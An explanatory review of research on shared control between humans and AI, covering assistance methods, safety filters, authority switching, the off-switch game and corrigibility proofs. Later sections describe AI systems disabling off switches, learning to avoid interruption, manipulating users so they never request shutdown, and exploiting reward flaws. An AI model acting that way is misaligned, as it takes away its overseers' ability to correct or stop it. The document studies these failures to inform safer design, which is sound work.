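Takeover is also blending, with an α that is always 0 or 1. If the AI drives the arm left at full speed while the owner pushes right at full speed, the arm stands still under equal blending but goes right under takeover. Unlike equal blending, takeover gives an owner who never lets go of the stick almost plain teleoperation, so they can still do roughly what they could have done alone.

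### Helping before the goal is certain

Many systems wait to help until they have predicted the person's goal, which can leave the person without help for most of the task. In a later experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food from a plate. A predict-then-act system helped only 31% of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to predict the goal confidently enough to start helping.

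*Hindsight optimisation*, which Javdani and colleagues proposed in 2015, helps with all the likely goals at once. It maintains a belief b(g) over goals and updates it by Bayes' rule from the joystick input u. The update uses a human model in which inputs that lead efficiently to the person's goal are more likely. As in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, only the person's inputs count as evidence, so the robot's own movements don't strengthen its belief in a goal.

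The second step is to choose an action. For each goal, the *cost-to-go* Q_g is the total cost still to come if the robot, with its arm at position x, takes action a now and then acts as well as possible for that goal. The robot averages this over its belief and picks the action with the lowest result:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

This formula approximates the solution to a POMDP that would take too long to solve exactly. Each Q_g is computed as if the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards, so the formula accounts for uncertainty about the goal only at the current step. The cost also includes a penalty for departing from the person's command.

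Suppose a cup and a pen lie 40 cm in front of the gripper, the cup 30 cm to the left and the pen 30 cm to the right. Both are 50 cm away. Leave the joystick penalty aside and let the cost be the distance still to travel. After a 10 cm move, the distances are:

| Move | To the cup | To the pen | Average at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 44.1 cm |
| Straight ahead | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
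| Straight towards the pen | 48.2 cm | 40.0 cm | 44.1 cm |

Going straight ahead brings the gripper 7.6 cm closer to whichever object the owner wants, so the robot can help before it has any idea which one that is. Heading for the cup becomes the best of the three moves once the robot is more than about 70% sure that the owner wants the cup. A robot that can move in any direction turns gradually towards the cup as it becomes surer.

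When the gripper is on the line between the two objects, each centimetre towards one is a centimetre away from the other. If the robot's belief about which object the user wants is split 50–50, no movement of its own helps, so it just follows the joystick. As the belief shifts towards one object, the robot's help grows in proportion.

The robot never acts just to learn the goal. Suppose that backing away by 5 cm would make the owner's next push easier to interpret. The formula counts the extra distance but no benefit, because it assumes that the goal will be known on the next step whatever the robot does. Javdani and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a person at a joystick constantly supplies information and would probably find it frustrating if the robot worked against them to get more. The same assumption would work badly if the owner were absent. A robot deciding whether to shred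 the receipts would keep waiting, without ever asking, for an answer it expected at any moment.

In a study with ten people who picked up objects with a robot arm, hindsight optimisation was significantly faster than blending and needed less joystick input. But the participants didn't prefer it. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), which was not significantly different from neutral. One complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own. In the harder feeding task, people did prefer hindsight optimisation, so they may accept losing some control when steering is tedious enough.

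The method assumes that people steer as if nobody were helping, but some participants in the first study let the robot do most of the steering and touched the joystick only when the robot headed for the wrong object. This is sensible, but it means that a person who does nothing may be approving of the robot's course, which the method's model of the human cannot represent.

### No worse than the human alone

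A robot that helps with the most likely goals can still hinder someone with an unlikely one. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this with Interventional Diffusion Assistance, a system in which the AI overrides the human only if its own action is better for *every* possible goal.

The human is the pilot and the AI is the copilot. The copilot is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, here from the actions of an expert program. It adds some noise to the pilot's command and then removes it, which moves the command closer to something the expert might have done. A separate rule then decides whose command the machine executes. Write Q_E(s, a; g) for the total reward if the machine takes action a in state s and the expert then flies it to goal g. The copilot's action replaces the pilot's only if

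Q_E(s, a_AI; g) > Q_E(s, a_H; g) for every goal g

In the video game Lunar Lander, for example, the pilot has to land a rocket in one of nine places. If the rocket is about to tip over, the copilot rights it, because that is better for all nine. If the rocket drifts left, the copilot doesn't intervene, because the pilot may want to land there. The copilot doesn't need to know which place the pilot has in mind, but the designer needs a complete list. If a robot arm's listed goals all involved delivering a cup of coffee upright, the copilot would override an owner who wanted to pour the coffee away.

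McMahan and colleagues state a theorem with two parts:

1. If the pilot is near-optimal, so that their actions have nearly the highest possible Q_E, the pair does at least as well as the pilot alone.
2. If the pilot is very poor, so that their actions have nearly the lowest possible Q_E, the pair does at least as well as the copilot.

The first part covers people who hardly need help. It holds because the copilot can rarely find a better action than theirs and so rarely intervenes. The second part doesn't include the pilot's own performance, so it protects the pilot only if the copilot is the better of the two, which isn't always the case. In a simulated arm-reaching task, a pilot program with random errors hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and none when the copilot replaced every command.

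The proof of the second part also has a gap. It assumes that whenever the copilot holds back, the pilot's action is at least as good as the copilot's for the pilot's actual goal. But the copilot holds back if the pilot's action is at least as good for *any* goal on the list. A pilot who steers steadily towards the wrong landing place therefore gets no correction, however badly this serves their real goal.

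Most people are neither near-optimal nor very poor. For them, McMahan and colleagues prove only

J(pair) ≥ J(pilot) − β · R · (γ / (1 − γ))² · δ

where J is the expected total reward, β measures how often the copilot intervenes, R is the range of the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the average difference between the two policies, which is at most 2. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the squared term is 9,801, while the total reward can vary by only 100. If δ is 1, the bound says nothing unless β is below about 1%.

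The rule can leave a pilot worse off, though the loose bound alone doesn't prove this. Q_E assumes that an expert will take over after the current action, when the pilot will usually still be flying. Suppose a pilot wants to land a drone on one of two pads. A fast route leads to a fork that the pilot must take at speed, and a slow route leads to a fork that is easy to take. Whichever pad is the goal, an expert would earn 10 points by the fast route and 8 by the slow one. This pilot also earns 8 by the slow route, but on the fast route they take the wrong branch half the time and earn nothing, so they average only 5. They therefore choose the slow route, but the copilot overrides them because the fast route has the higher Q_E for both pads. If the pilot then takes the wrong branch at the fork, the copilot doesn't correct them, because that branch would be right for the other pad. The pair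 averages 5 points, while the pilot alone would have earned 8.

The designer could close this gap by computing the values as if the *pilot* will continue. If every intervention is better for the true goal than the pilot's action, as measured by these values, then the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, implies that the pair does at least as well as the pilot alone. But the designer would need an accurate model of each pilot, and the pilot would have to keep flying the same way once they had help. McMahan and colleagues chose the expert's values partly so that one system could serve everybody.

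In practice the rule did well. Eight beginners played Lunar Lander under three conditions:

| | Landed in the right place | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Copilot with the intervention rule | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

With the rule, the players felt they had about as much influence as when they flew alone, but they crashed more than twice as often as with the copilot that was always active. A designer who cares only about crashes would prefer that copilot.

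The part of the theorem meant to protect near-optimal pilots also depends on having the correct set of goals. In the reaching task, an expert program hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with the rule, but slightly fewer, 18.0, when the rule used an approximate set of goals.

### Two weak controllers, one better pair

With the intervention rule, the human is in control unless the AI steps in. *SAPS* works the other way round, so the robot acts unless the human does. The robot's part is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Fourteen people used the system in simulation and thirteen used it with a real arm, which they watched through a webcam while they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

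| | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blending by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

On the real arm, people who could take over from the robot succeeded more than twice as often as people working alone, and they steered only 44% of the time. The robot fails when objects aren't where they were in its training data, and people struggle to make precise movements while watching through a webcam. A person can steer the robot back to a situation like those in its training data and then let it finish.

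In simulation, equal blending did no better than the person alone, probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the robot's input, which led to the standstill described earlier. When expert users worked in the same room as the arm, they closed a drawer every time by teleoperation alone but only 80% of the time with equal blending.

Success rates also don't measure whether people want the help. A man with quadriplegia and a lot of experience with robot arms finished the real-arm tasks 15.5% faster with *SAPS* and succeeded equally often. He still ranked teleoperation first and found it less work. If θ includes wanting to do things oneself, this assistance did worse than the human alone, even though it did at least as well on every measure of the task.

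When an AI's help depends on its guess about the person's goal, it also depends on how the AI learned to guess. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system in which the reward trains both how the AI interprets the person's movements and how much it helps. BRACE sets the blending weight α based on the situation, its full belief over goals, and how close the obstacles are.

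BRACE succeeded in 81.5% of trials when the researchers trained the belief first and then froze it, and in 94.9% when they instead continued by training both parts together. Farhadi and colleagues explain that a belief can be accurate on average but wrong at the worst moments, such as in a narrow passage, where the AI then backs off just when the person needs help. In a study in which twelve people steered a cursor to a target, 98.3% of attempts succeeded with BRACE, compared with 92.5% with McMahan and colleagues' system and 72.1% without help. The tests with robot arms used simulated people.

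Farhadi and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that joint training beats guessing the goal first and then helping. As stated, though, the theorem compares BRACE's choice of α with that of a system that knows the goal, so the support for joint training comes from the experiments. Another theorem, that the AI should help less when it is less sure of the goal, assumes that extra help is worth more when the belief is more concentrated. That assumption is false in the example of the cup and the pen, where the robot can be fully confident that moving straight ahead helps.

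Joint training may make it harder for the person to correct the AI. BRACE shows users its current estimate of their goal so that they can understand what it is doing. But the training rewards estimates that lead to good control, and these need not be the most accurate ones. If the estimate is inaccurate, the display may give the user a wrong idea of what to correct.

### Staying safe whatever the human does

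So far the guarantees have been about averages. Crashing 8.2% of the time is a great improvement on 85.8%, but nobody would call it safe. To keep a machine away from a particular bad outcome, engineers often use a *barrier function*, a number b(x) that is positive when the state x is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. For a cup that must not fall off the desk, b could be its distance from the edge. The condition for safety is

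rate of change of b ≥ −κ · b

where κ is a positive constant. So b may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero. If κ is 2 per second, the cup can approach the edge at up to 60 cm per second from 30 cm away, and at up to 10 cm per second from 5 cm away. At the edge itself it can't move outwards at all. A *safety filter* checks each command against this inequality and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

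Whether this works for every human input depends on where the filter sits. If it checks the combined command just before the motors receive it, the cup will stay on the desk whatever the owner does with the joystick, provided that the arm can brake hard enough and the filter has an accurate model of the arm and the desk. In some machines, however, the AI can only add a command to the human's. If the owner pushes the cup outwards at 50 cm per second, the AI has to push back at 40 cm per second when the cup is 5 cm from the edge, and at the full 50 when it reaches the edge. If the AI can manage only 30, the owner can push the cup off.

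To guarantee safety whatever the human does, the AI must be able to overpower the human near the edge of the safe region. The human then cannot correct the AI there if it is wrong about where that edge is. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system with faulty sensor data repeatedly intervened against the pilots, with catastrophic results.

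Uzun and Yildiz restrain the automation instead of the human. Their filter changes only the AI's part of the command to keep the pilot's workload within limits, and switching the AI off always satisfies those limits. They define workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. Too much work overloads pilots, and they may stop paying attention if they have too little.

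Their main point is that automation can in effect shift the limits meant to restrain it if those limits adapt to the aircraft's actual state. This could happen in an earlier method of theirs, where the acceptable range of workload depended on that state. If the automation develops a fault and slowly drifts, it changes the aircraft's path and the pilot's workload. The acceptable range moves with them, so the faulty command stays within the limits.

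The new method anchors the limits to an unassisted baseline. From the moment the automation switches on, a computer simulates the same aircraft with a model pilot and no help. The acceptable range follows this simulation, which the automation can't affect. A further barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one:

η² − eᵀWe ≥ 0

Here e is the difference between the real and simulated states, W is a matrix that weights the parts of that difference, and η sets how far apart the two may get. Uzun and Yildiz prove that a system starting within all these limits stays within them.

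They tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 whose pilot has to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows how the tracking error changed compared with the pilot alone, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Automation | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
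| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter prevents most of the harm from faults, but it also removes more than half of the benefit when the automation works. With reversed commands, the pair still does 11.1% worse than the pilot alone. The method limits how much worse the pair can do than the human alone, but it does not guarantee that the pair will never do worse.

The safety proof also doesn't cover arbitrary human input. It assumes that the pilot follows a known linear model with fixed gains and delays, and that the computer knows the path the pilot is trying to fly. A startled pilot who pulls the stick the wrong way doesn't fit the model, and the baseline then no longer describes how that pilot would have flown without assistance. Still, an unassisted baseline seems a good idea for other kinds of assistance too, since any limit that adapts to assisted behaviour can drift in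 the same way.

### Deciding who is in control

When only one party controls the machine at a time, somebody has to decide when to hand over control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats this as a game in which the human and the AI share one cost function. Taking over carries a penalty h for the human, in attention for example, and asking for a handover carries a penalty a for the AI. If the AI is in control and hasn't asked for a handover, a human who decides to take over does so only with probability p, since they might be tired or trust the AI too much.

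Let Δ be the amount the pair would save from now on if the human were in control. In simplified form, the choices are:

| | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| The AI keeps control | 0 |
| The human tries to take over | pΔ − h |
| The AI asks and the human takes over | Δ − h − a |

Trying to take over is better than leaving the AI in control if Δ is greater than h/p. An agreed handover is better still if Δ is greater than a/(1 − p). There is room between these two values only if

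p ≥ h / (h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the human should override when the saving is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the AI should ask for a handover when it is larger. If p is 0.3, an override is never the best choice, and the AI should ask whenever the saving exceeds 0.5. So an AI with an unreliable supervisor should ask for help sooner rather than rely on the supervisor to step in.

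Banik and Hovakimyan tested the policy on a simulated drone that has to descend to a target height. The simulated human gets there quickly but incurs a high penalty, while the autopilot is slower and incurs a lower one. The best switching policy had an average penalty of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the human alone and 45.6 for the autopilot alone. A simple rule that called in the human when the error was large and handed back control when it was small had a penalty of 55.3, which was worse than letting either one fly the whole way.

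The timing of the simple rule's switches is a likelier reason for its worse performance than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan blame, since it switched less often than the best policy (0.92 times per flight against 1.8). In their model, the penalty for a switch grows with the drone's distance from its target, so a rule that waits for a large error calls in the human when the penalty is largest. The best policy usually has the human fly first and hand over to the autopilot about two-thirds of the way through the flight.

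In the model, a pair that switches control well can't do worse than the human who starts in control would do alone, since the pair could always choose never to switch. With real people, this depends on knowing p, which the researchers set in advance for each part of the flight. They suggest estimating p as the share of opportunities on which the human overrides the AI, and alerting the human if p is too low. But the estimate would be the same whether a pilot left the autopilot alone because it was flying well or because they had stopped watching.

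## Stopping and overriding the AI

Rules for handing over control of a machine assume that the machine will give up control when a person takes over. An AI that plans ahead may have a reason not to, since it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that an AI has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what the human wants and trusts the human's judgement.

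### The off-switch game

An AI is considering one action, such as filing its owner's notes. The action has a value U for the owner, who knows what U is. The AI has only a probability for each possible value. It moves first and can

- act at once, without giving the owner a chance to object, for a value of U
- switch itself off, for a value of 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the owner either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

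Both players receive the same payoff, so this is a very small assistance game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it as a game of incomplete information, in which chance picks U and only the human learns its value.

A rational owner allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore leads to U or 0, whichever is larger, and the AI can expect

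E[max(U, 0)]

The quantity max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. The value of waiting is its average, so waiting is worth at least as much as acting, which is worth E[U], and at least as much as switching off, which is worth 0. If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose filing the notes is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. (This example and the versions of it below are illustrations made for this reference.) Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner prevents the loss.

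The proof works because the owner's decision depends on U. Lightning could also switch the AI off, but it would be just as likely to strike when the action was good as when it was bad. If the AI treated its owner's decision as equally unrelated to U, like the assistant that mistook its owner's hand for a sticky drawer, waiting would be worth some fixed fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

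Owners also make mistakes. If this one misjudges the proposal with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

Waiting is the AI's best option until e reaches about 43%. Above that, it does better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

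They also work out the case of a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the best alternative by

Δ = σ² · E[slope of π_H] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π_H is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, and its slope measures how strongly the human's choice responds to that value. A correction is any decision that goes against the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains because corrections depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random.

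Since the first term grows with σ², a designer can give the AI a stronger reason to wait by making it more uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the pair does best when the AI is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. An AI that is more uncertain than that achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### An owner who can do the job alone

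In this game, nobody files the notes if the AI is off. Now let the owner sort them by hand, for a value of 4 whichever way they want them. Standing aside is then worth 4 to the pair, and so is a decision by the owner to stop the AI. Waiting is worth

0.6 × [10(1 − e) + 4e] + 0.4 × [4(1 − e) − 20e] = 7.6 − 13.2e

This falls below 4 at an error rate of about 27%, compared with the earlier limit of 43%. A capable owner therefore has to be a better judge before it makes sense for the AI to propose anything. If their judgment isn't good enough, the AI leaves the job to them, so they lose its help but keep control of their notes.

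Waiting is also now better than acting without permission up to an owner error rate of 73%, rather than 57%. If the owner wrongly stops the AI, the pair loses 6 points instead of 10, because the owner then does the job. If the owner rightly stops it, the pair gains 24 points instead of 20.

The difference matters more as the AI grows surer that filing is right. The table gives the highest error rate at which waiting is still the best choice:

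| Probability that filing is right | Best alternative to waiting | Owner can only stop the AI | Owner can also do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Not acting | 43% | 27% |
| 0.9 | Acting | 18% | 31% |
| 0.99 | Acting | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | Acting | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Once the AI's main alternative to asking is acting, an owner who can do the job can make up to twice as many mistakes as one who can't before the AI stops asking. But this only slows the decline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain of U has no reason to wait for the human unless the human never makes a mistake.

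This is the basis of an objection called *fully updated deference*. Once an AI has learned everything it expects to learn from its owner about the owner's wishes, it will attribute any remaining disagreement to the owner's error and will no longer have a reason to wait. This does little harm if the AI's confidence is accurate, since an AI that is 99.9% sure will be wrong about once in a thousand times. It does a lot of harm if the AI is confident and wrong, which is the main case people want an off switch for. The game also assumes that the AI can learn about U only from the human's decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that another source of information could remove the incentive to wait.

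### An AI that is wrong from the start

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a game in which an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. The human can give advice but can't act. In one AI out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the AI value the risky action at +54 when θ is 1.

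The faulty AI prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human advises. In 5% of games, the AI is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these games loses 50 points, which lowers the average over all games by 2.5 points. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9 points, so no advice can make the game worth playing.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to follow it, because the faulty AI still expects to score more by continuing. Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the response, so that the instruction always stops the AI, whatever it believes. The human can then recommend the safe action every time and shut down any AI that does something else. That earns 1 point from each of the nine sound AIs and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

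A hard-coded switch still fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey tries to remove the incentive to avoid them by rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a sound AI shuts itself down, and the human gets nothing. If the reward exactly equals the value the AI expects from continuing, a trivial gain or loss elsewhere can determine whether it shuts down.

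The theorem about waiting doesn't cover this AI, because the theorem assumes that the AI's beliefs about U are correct. Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that designers should give the AI a broader prior that allows for a sign error. Carey answers that the prior would then have to cover everything that might matter. Nobody can compute exactly with such a prior, and any approximation may have bugs. Carey would rather look for a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small module that engineers can verify. This seems right, because people need the switch most when the rest of the design has failed.

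### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI helps a human delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

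| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide from the computer's version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The pair earns 1 on average.

The pair can do better if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits for approval only when it has code for 2.0. The human then knows that any request concerns code for 2.0, and agrees only if the computer runs 2.0. The pair earns 7/4, the highest possible score. So an AI that shares its human's goals may do best to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. Under this policy, a human with version 2.0 loses a point whenever the AI has code for 1.0, and cannot prevent this.

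Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. It would be natural to expect steady progress between these extremes, with better-informed humans getting more requests. A second example shows otherwise. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

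| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the AI should always wait, and the pair earns 1 point on average. If the human can see the whole number, the AI should run type A code at once and wait only with type B, and the average rises to 4/3. The pair can then run the code in every case except the one that would lose 5 points, but only if the AI asks solely when it has type B code. As a result, a person with version 1.1 loses 2 points whenever the AI has type A code, and can no longer stop it as they could when they saw only the first digit.

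The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell the human what it has seen. In the first game, a truthful statement about the code would let the human make the right decision every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can report everything it observes can always wait. Communication is less dependable when the AI can send only a limited set of messages, and they construct games in which adding one possible message makes the AI switch from always waiting to almost never waiting.

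Nobody knows how common such cases are outside constructed examples, a question Garber and colleagues also raise. Their games last one round, and asking carries no penalty. The examples show that an AI can ask whenever asking helps and still rarely ask.

### What a working switch guarantees

So far the AI waits, or doesn't, depending on its sums. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead define how an AI should behave and ask what follows for the human. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might carry on after a user has asked it to stop, or influence the user so that they never ask. *Shutdown instructability* excludes both. It has three parts:

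- *Obedience*: if the human requests a shutdown, the AI shuts down, together with any other AI it has created.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to be worse off if the AI continues. The AI must behave in a way that ensures this.
- *Caution*: a shutdown would leave the human with an expected value of at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

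An AI that meets all three conditions benefits the human on average. If continuing is worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks and the obedient AI stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. This gives the first of these inequalities, and caution gives the second:

E[U] ≥ E[U if the AI shuts down] ≥ 0

Without caution, an AI could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would never want to stop it.

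Carey and Everitt point out that the designer can set the neutral level anywhere. If it is set at what the human would achieve alone, the theorem guarantees that the pair does no worse than that. Caution then becomes demanding, because the human must be able to take over the job after a shutdown without losing anything. For example, an assistant that empties every drawer onto the floor before sorting the contents would fail this requirement halfway through, unless the owner could easily put everything back.

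Weaker definitions allow more kinds of resistance and manipulation. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) requires only that an AI shut down eventually, and acknowledges that this permits temporary resistance and improper influence on the decision. Shutdown instructability rules out both, but allows some other kinds of manipulation if the AI also does enough good. In Carey and Everitt's example, a vigilant human would not shut down an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

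Vigilance is also demanding, because people have to supervise the AI all the time and understand enough about its plans. Carey and Everitt therefore consider *shutdown alignment*, under which the AI shuts down whenever it should, with or without a request. This works even when nobody is watching. But it doesn't put the human in control, since an AI could manipulate its user and ignore what they say, yet still shut down when it should.

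### Corrigible but harmful, helpful but out of control

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent by giving an example of each without the other. In the first example, the AI tells the truth, waits for permission and would stop if told to. Its action is worth −2 and a shutdown is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so the pair ends up with −2. In the second, the AI disables its off switch and takes an action that is always worth a small positive amount. The human benefits, but could not have stopped the AI if the action had been harmful.

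This is compatible with Carey and Everitt's theorem, because the human in the first example isn't vigilant and the AI isn't cautious. A vigilant human would still end up with −1. Vigilance would be enough if that human could do the job alone after the shutdown for a value of 0 or more. Corrigibility lets people stop an AI, but how much that helps them depends on their judgement and on what they can do next.

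Nayebi also proposes a design that secures both properties under certain conditions. The AI's objective has five parts, in order of priority: wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes, and do the task. The parts are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for acting without permission. In a one-round game, such an AI always waits, even if it misunderstands the task or is certain that it knows best. A sign error like the one in Carey's game would affect what it proposes but not whether it asks. If the human is vigilant and a shutdown does no harm, the human also benefits on average.

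The drawback is that the AI waits for everyone, including toddlers. It also has to learn what counts as truthful or irreversible, and the bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to its errors in learning this.

Over several rounds, the weights can satisfy the proof's conditions only if the discount factor is below 0.5, meaning each round counts for less than half as much as the one before. Designers usually want an AI to look much further ahead than that. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

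### Two AIs and one human

When several AIs work for the same person, whether one of them should let the human choose its action can depend on what the others do. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two AIs that can each take one of two actions or let the human choose for them. The paper defines a game as corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both AIs to let the human choose.

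One of their examples could describe two industrial robots, each of which has to process resource X or resource Y. They share the following payoffs but don't know which of the two preferences the human has:

| Robot 1 takes | Robot 2 takes | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 3 | 3 |
| X | Y | 4 | 1 |
| Y | X | 1 | 4 |
| Y | Y | 2 | 2 |

If the two preferences are equally likely and neither robot asks, the robots do best to take X together, for 3 points. If one takes X and the other asks a reliable human, they average 3.5. If both ask, they get 4. If the human sometimes picks the worst available option instead of the best, each robot still has a reason to ask with these payoffs, as long as the human picks the best option more than two-thirds of the time.

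In this example, each robot has one best resource for each preference, whatever the other robot does. But if the robots think they might be in a game where each one's best action depends on what the other does, there is a range in which they ask less as the human becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and hard to predict, and they recommend checking for it when designing such a system.

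In another model, an AI defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human who has seen the attacker's move. If the human is always right, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs makes asking worthwhile. If the human chooses by tossing a coin, asking is never better than acting. The AI also asks less often when it has more possible moves, because it then learns less from an unreliable human's answer.

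The humans in these games follow a fixed rule and speak only when an AI asks them. The results therefore apply to requests for guidance, but not to cases where a person intervenes without being asked or takes over one robot's work while the other keeps running.

### Learning while a human overrides

An AI that learns by trial and error may be overridden thousands of times during its training. What it learns from this depends on the learning rule. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, introduce the *modified-action Markov decision process* for this question. It is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition:

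P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a takes place in state s if the AI's policy is π. Without overrides, it is the probability that the policy picks a. If an owner always stops the assistant from shredding papers, P_A is 0 for shredding, however often the policy picks it. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects an AI before letting it continue.

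Many learning rules keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ · Q(s', a')

where s' is the next state. The rules differ in which next action a' they put into the target:

| Learning rule | Next action in the target | Includes overrides? | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
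| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | No | Best policy for a world without overrides |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the AI's own policy | No | Best policy for a world without overrides |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually took place | Yes | Allows for later overrides but not for one on the present action; may never settle |

Suppose that continuing from s' is worth 10, being stopped there is worth 0, and the owner stops the assistant half the time. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value s' at 10. Under Empirical Sarsa, the owner's interruptions lower that value to 5, so the assistant would prefer a state worth 7 where nobody intervenes.

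Evolution strategies have no such target. They try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most total reward with overrides in effect, so they can favour any policy that reduces the reward the AI loses to overrides.

Langlois and Everitt prove the results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, and prove that Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution. A learning rule's target is a better guide to whether it ignores overrides than the distinction earlier work suggested, between rules that learn about the policy they are following and rules that learn about a different one. Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

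In tests on two small grid worlds, learning algorithms that ignore overrides behaved well in one and badly in the other. In the first, a supervisor could interrupt the AI unless the AI disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which ignore overrides, left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. In the second, the AI could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. A human's correction and damage to the AI's own controls both change the action that takes place, so a learning rule treats them the same way. A designer can get good behaviour in both worlds only by treating the drunkenness as part of the environment and the interruption as an override.

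In a third task, the reward had a flaw that the AI could exploit, and a supervisor stopped any AI that did so in a simulated test. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept exploiting the flaw, so the supervisor stopped them every time and they earned little reward. Langlois and Everitt consider these two algorithms arguably the most preferable of the four because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

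The proofs apply to AIs that store a separate estimate for every action in every state, and they require each action to be carried out in each state again and again. If the owner always blocks an action, this condition fails, and the AI may never learn the action's value.

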